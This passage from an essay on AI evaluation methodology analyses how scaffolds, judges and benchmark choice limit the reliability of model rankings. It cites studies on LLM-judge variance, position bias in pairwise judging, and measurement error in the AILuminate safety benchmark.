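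In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in real capability tests of agents. They estimated that adding unlimited tasks to a benchmark would raise the reliability of its model ranking by at most 0.10, mostly because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. For safety, Gringras attributes about 59% of the random variance to the model × benchmark interaction, though this estimate comes from only five models.

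Judges impose a similar limit. With one judge and unlimited questions on a single benchmark, the coefficient can't exceed V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × judge)). *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) estimated this ceiling for MT-Bench, a test of chatbot quality, using a general 0 to 5 scale. The ceiling was 0.60 when estimated from nine judges, including a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, and 0.80 when estimated from the six current judges alone. Reliability therefore depends on which judges the testers would consider using.

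In a smaller experiment with other prompts, having judges pick the better of two replies instead of giving a score raised the ceiling to 0.99. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first. Testers can balance this out by showing each pair in both orders. Safety benchmarks could also ask which of two replies is safer, although that wouldn't show whether either is safe enough.

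Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, decomposed the error variance in the average score for 141 replies from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, disagreements between judges about particular replies for 16.7%, and the choice of replies within each harm category for 20.8%. These shares can't be carried over to the ranking, because a judge that is equally strict with every model adds to the 43.8% without reordering anything, and the analysis leaves out the model × judge term, which does reorder models.

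Messing also shows why a large sample can mislead. In a simulation with chatbot comparisons, 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the right answer only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons, and more often with 100. The extra comparisons narrowed the interval around that judge's average without bringing it closer to the whole panel's average.

The split also depends on what the compilers want to rank. On the definition reading described earlier, the model × benchmark term is part of what they are measuring, so it doesn't count as error. With judging held fixed, the example's coefficient rises from 0.15 to 0.93. Hardy and colleagues found a similar contrast. The benchmarks ranked particular pairings of model and scaffold with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, but ranked the underlying models with a reliability of 0.15 to 0.84.
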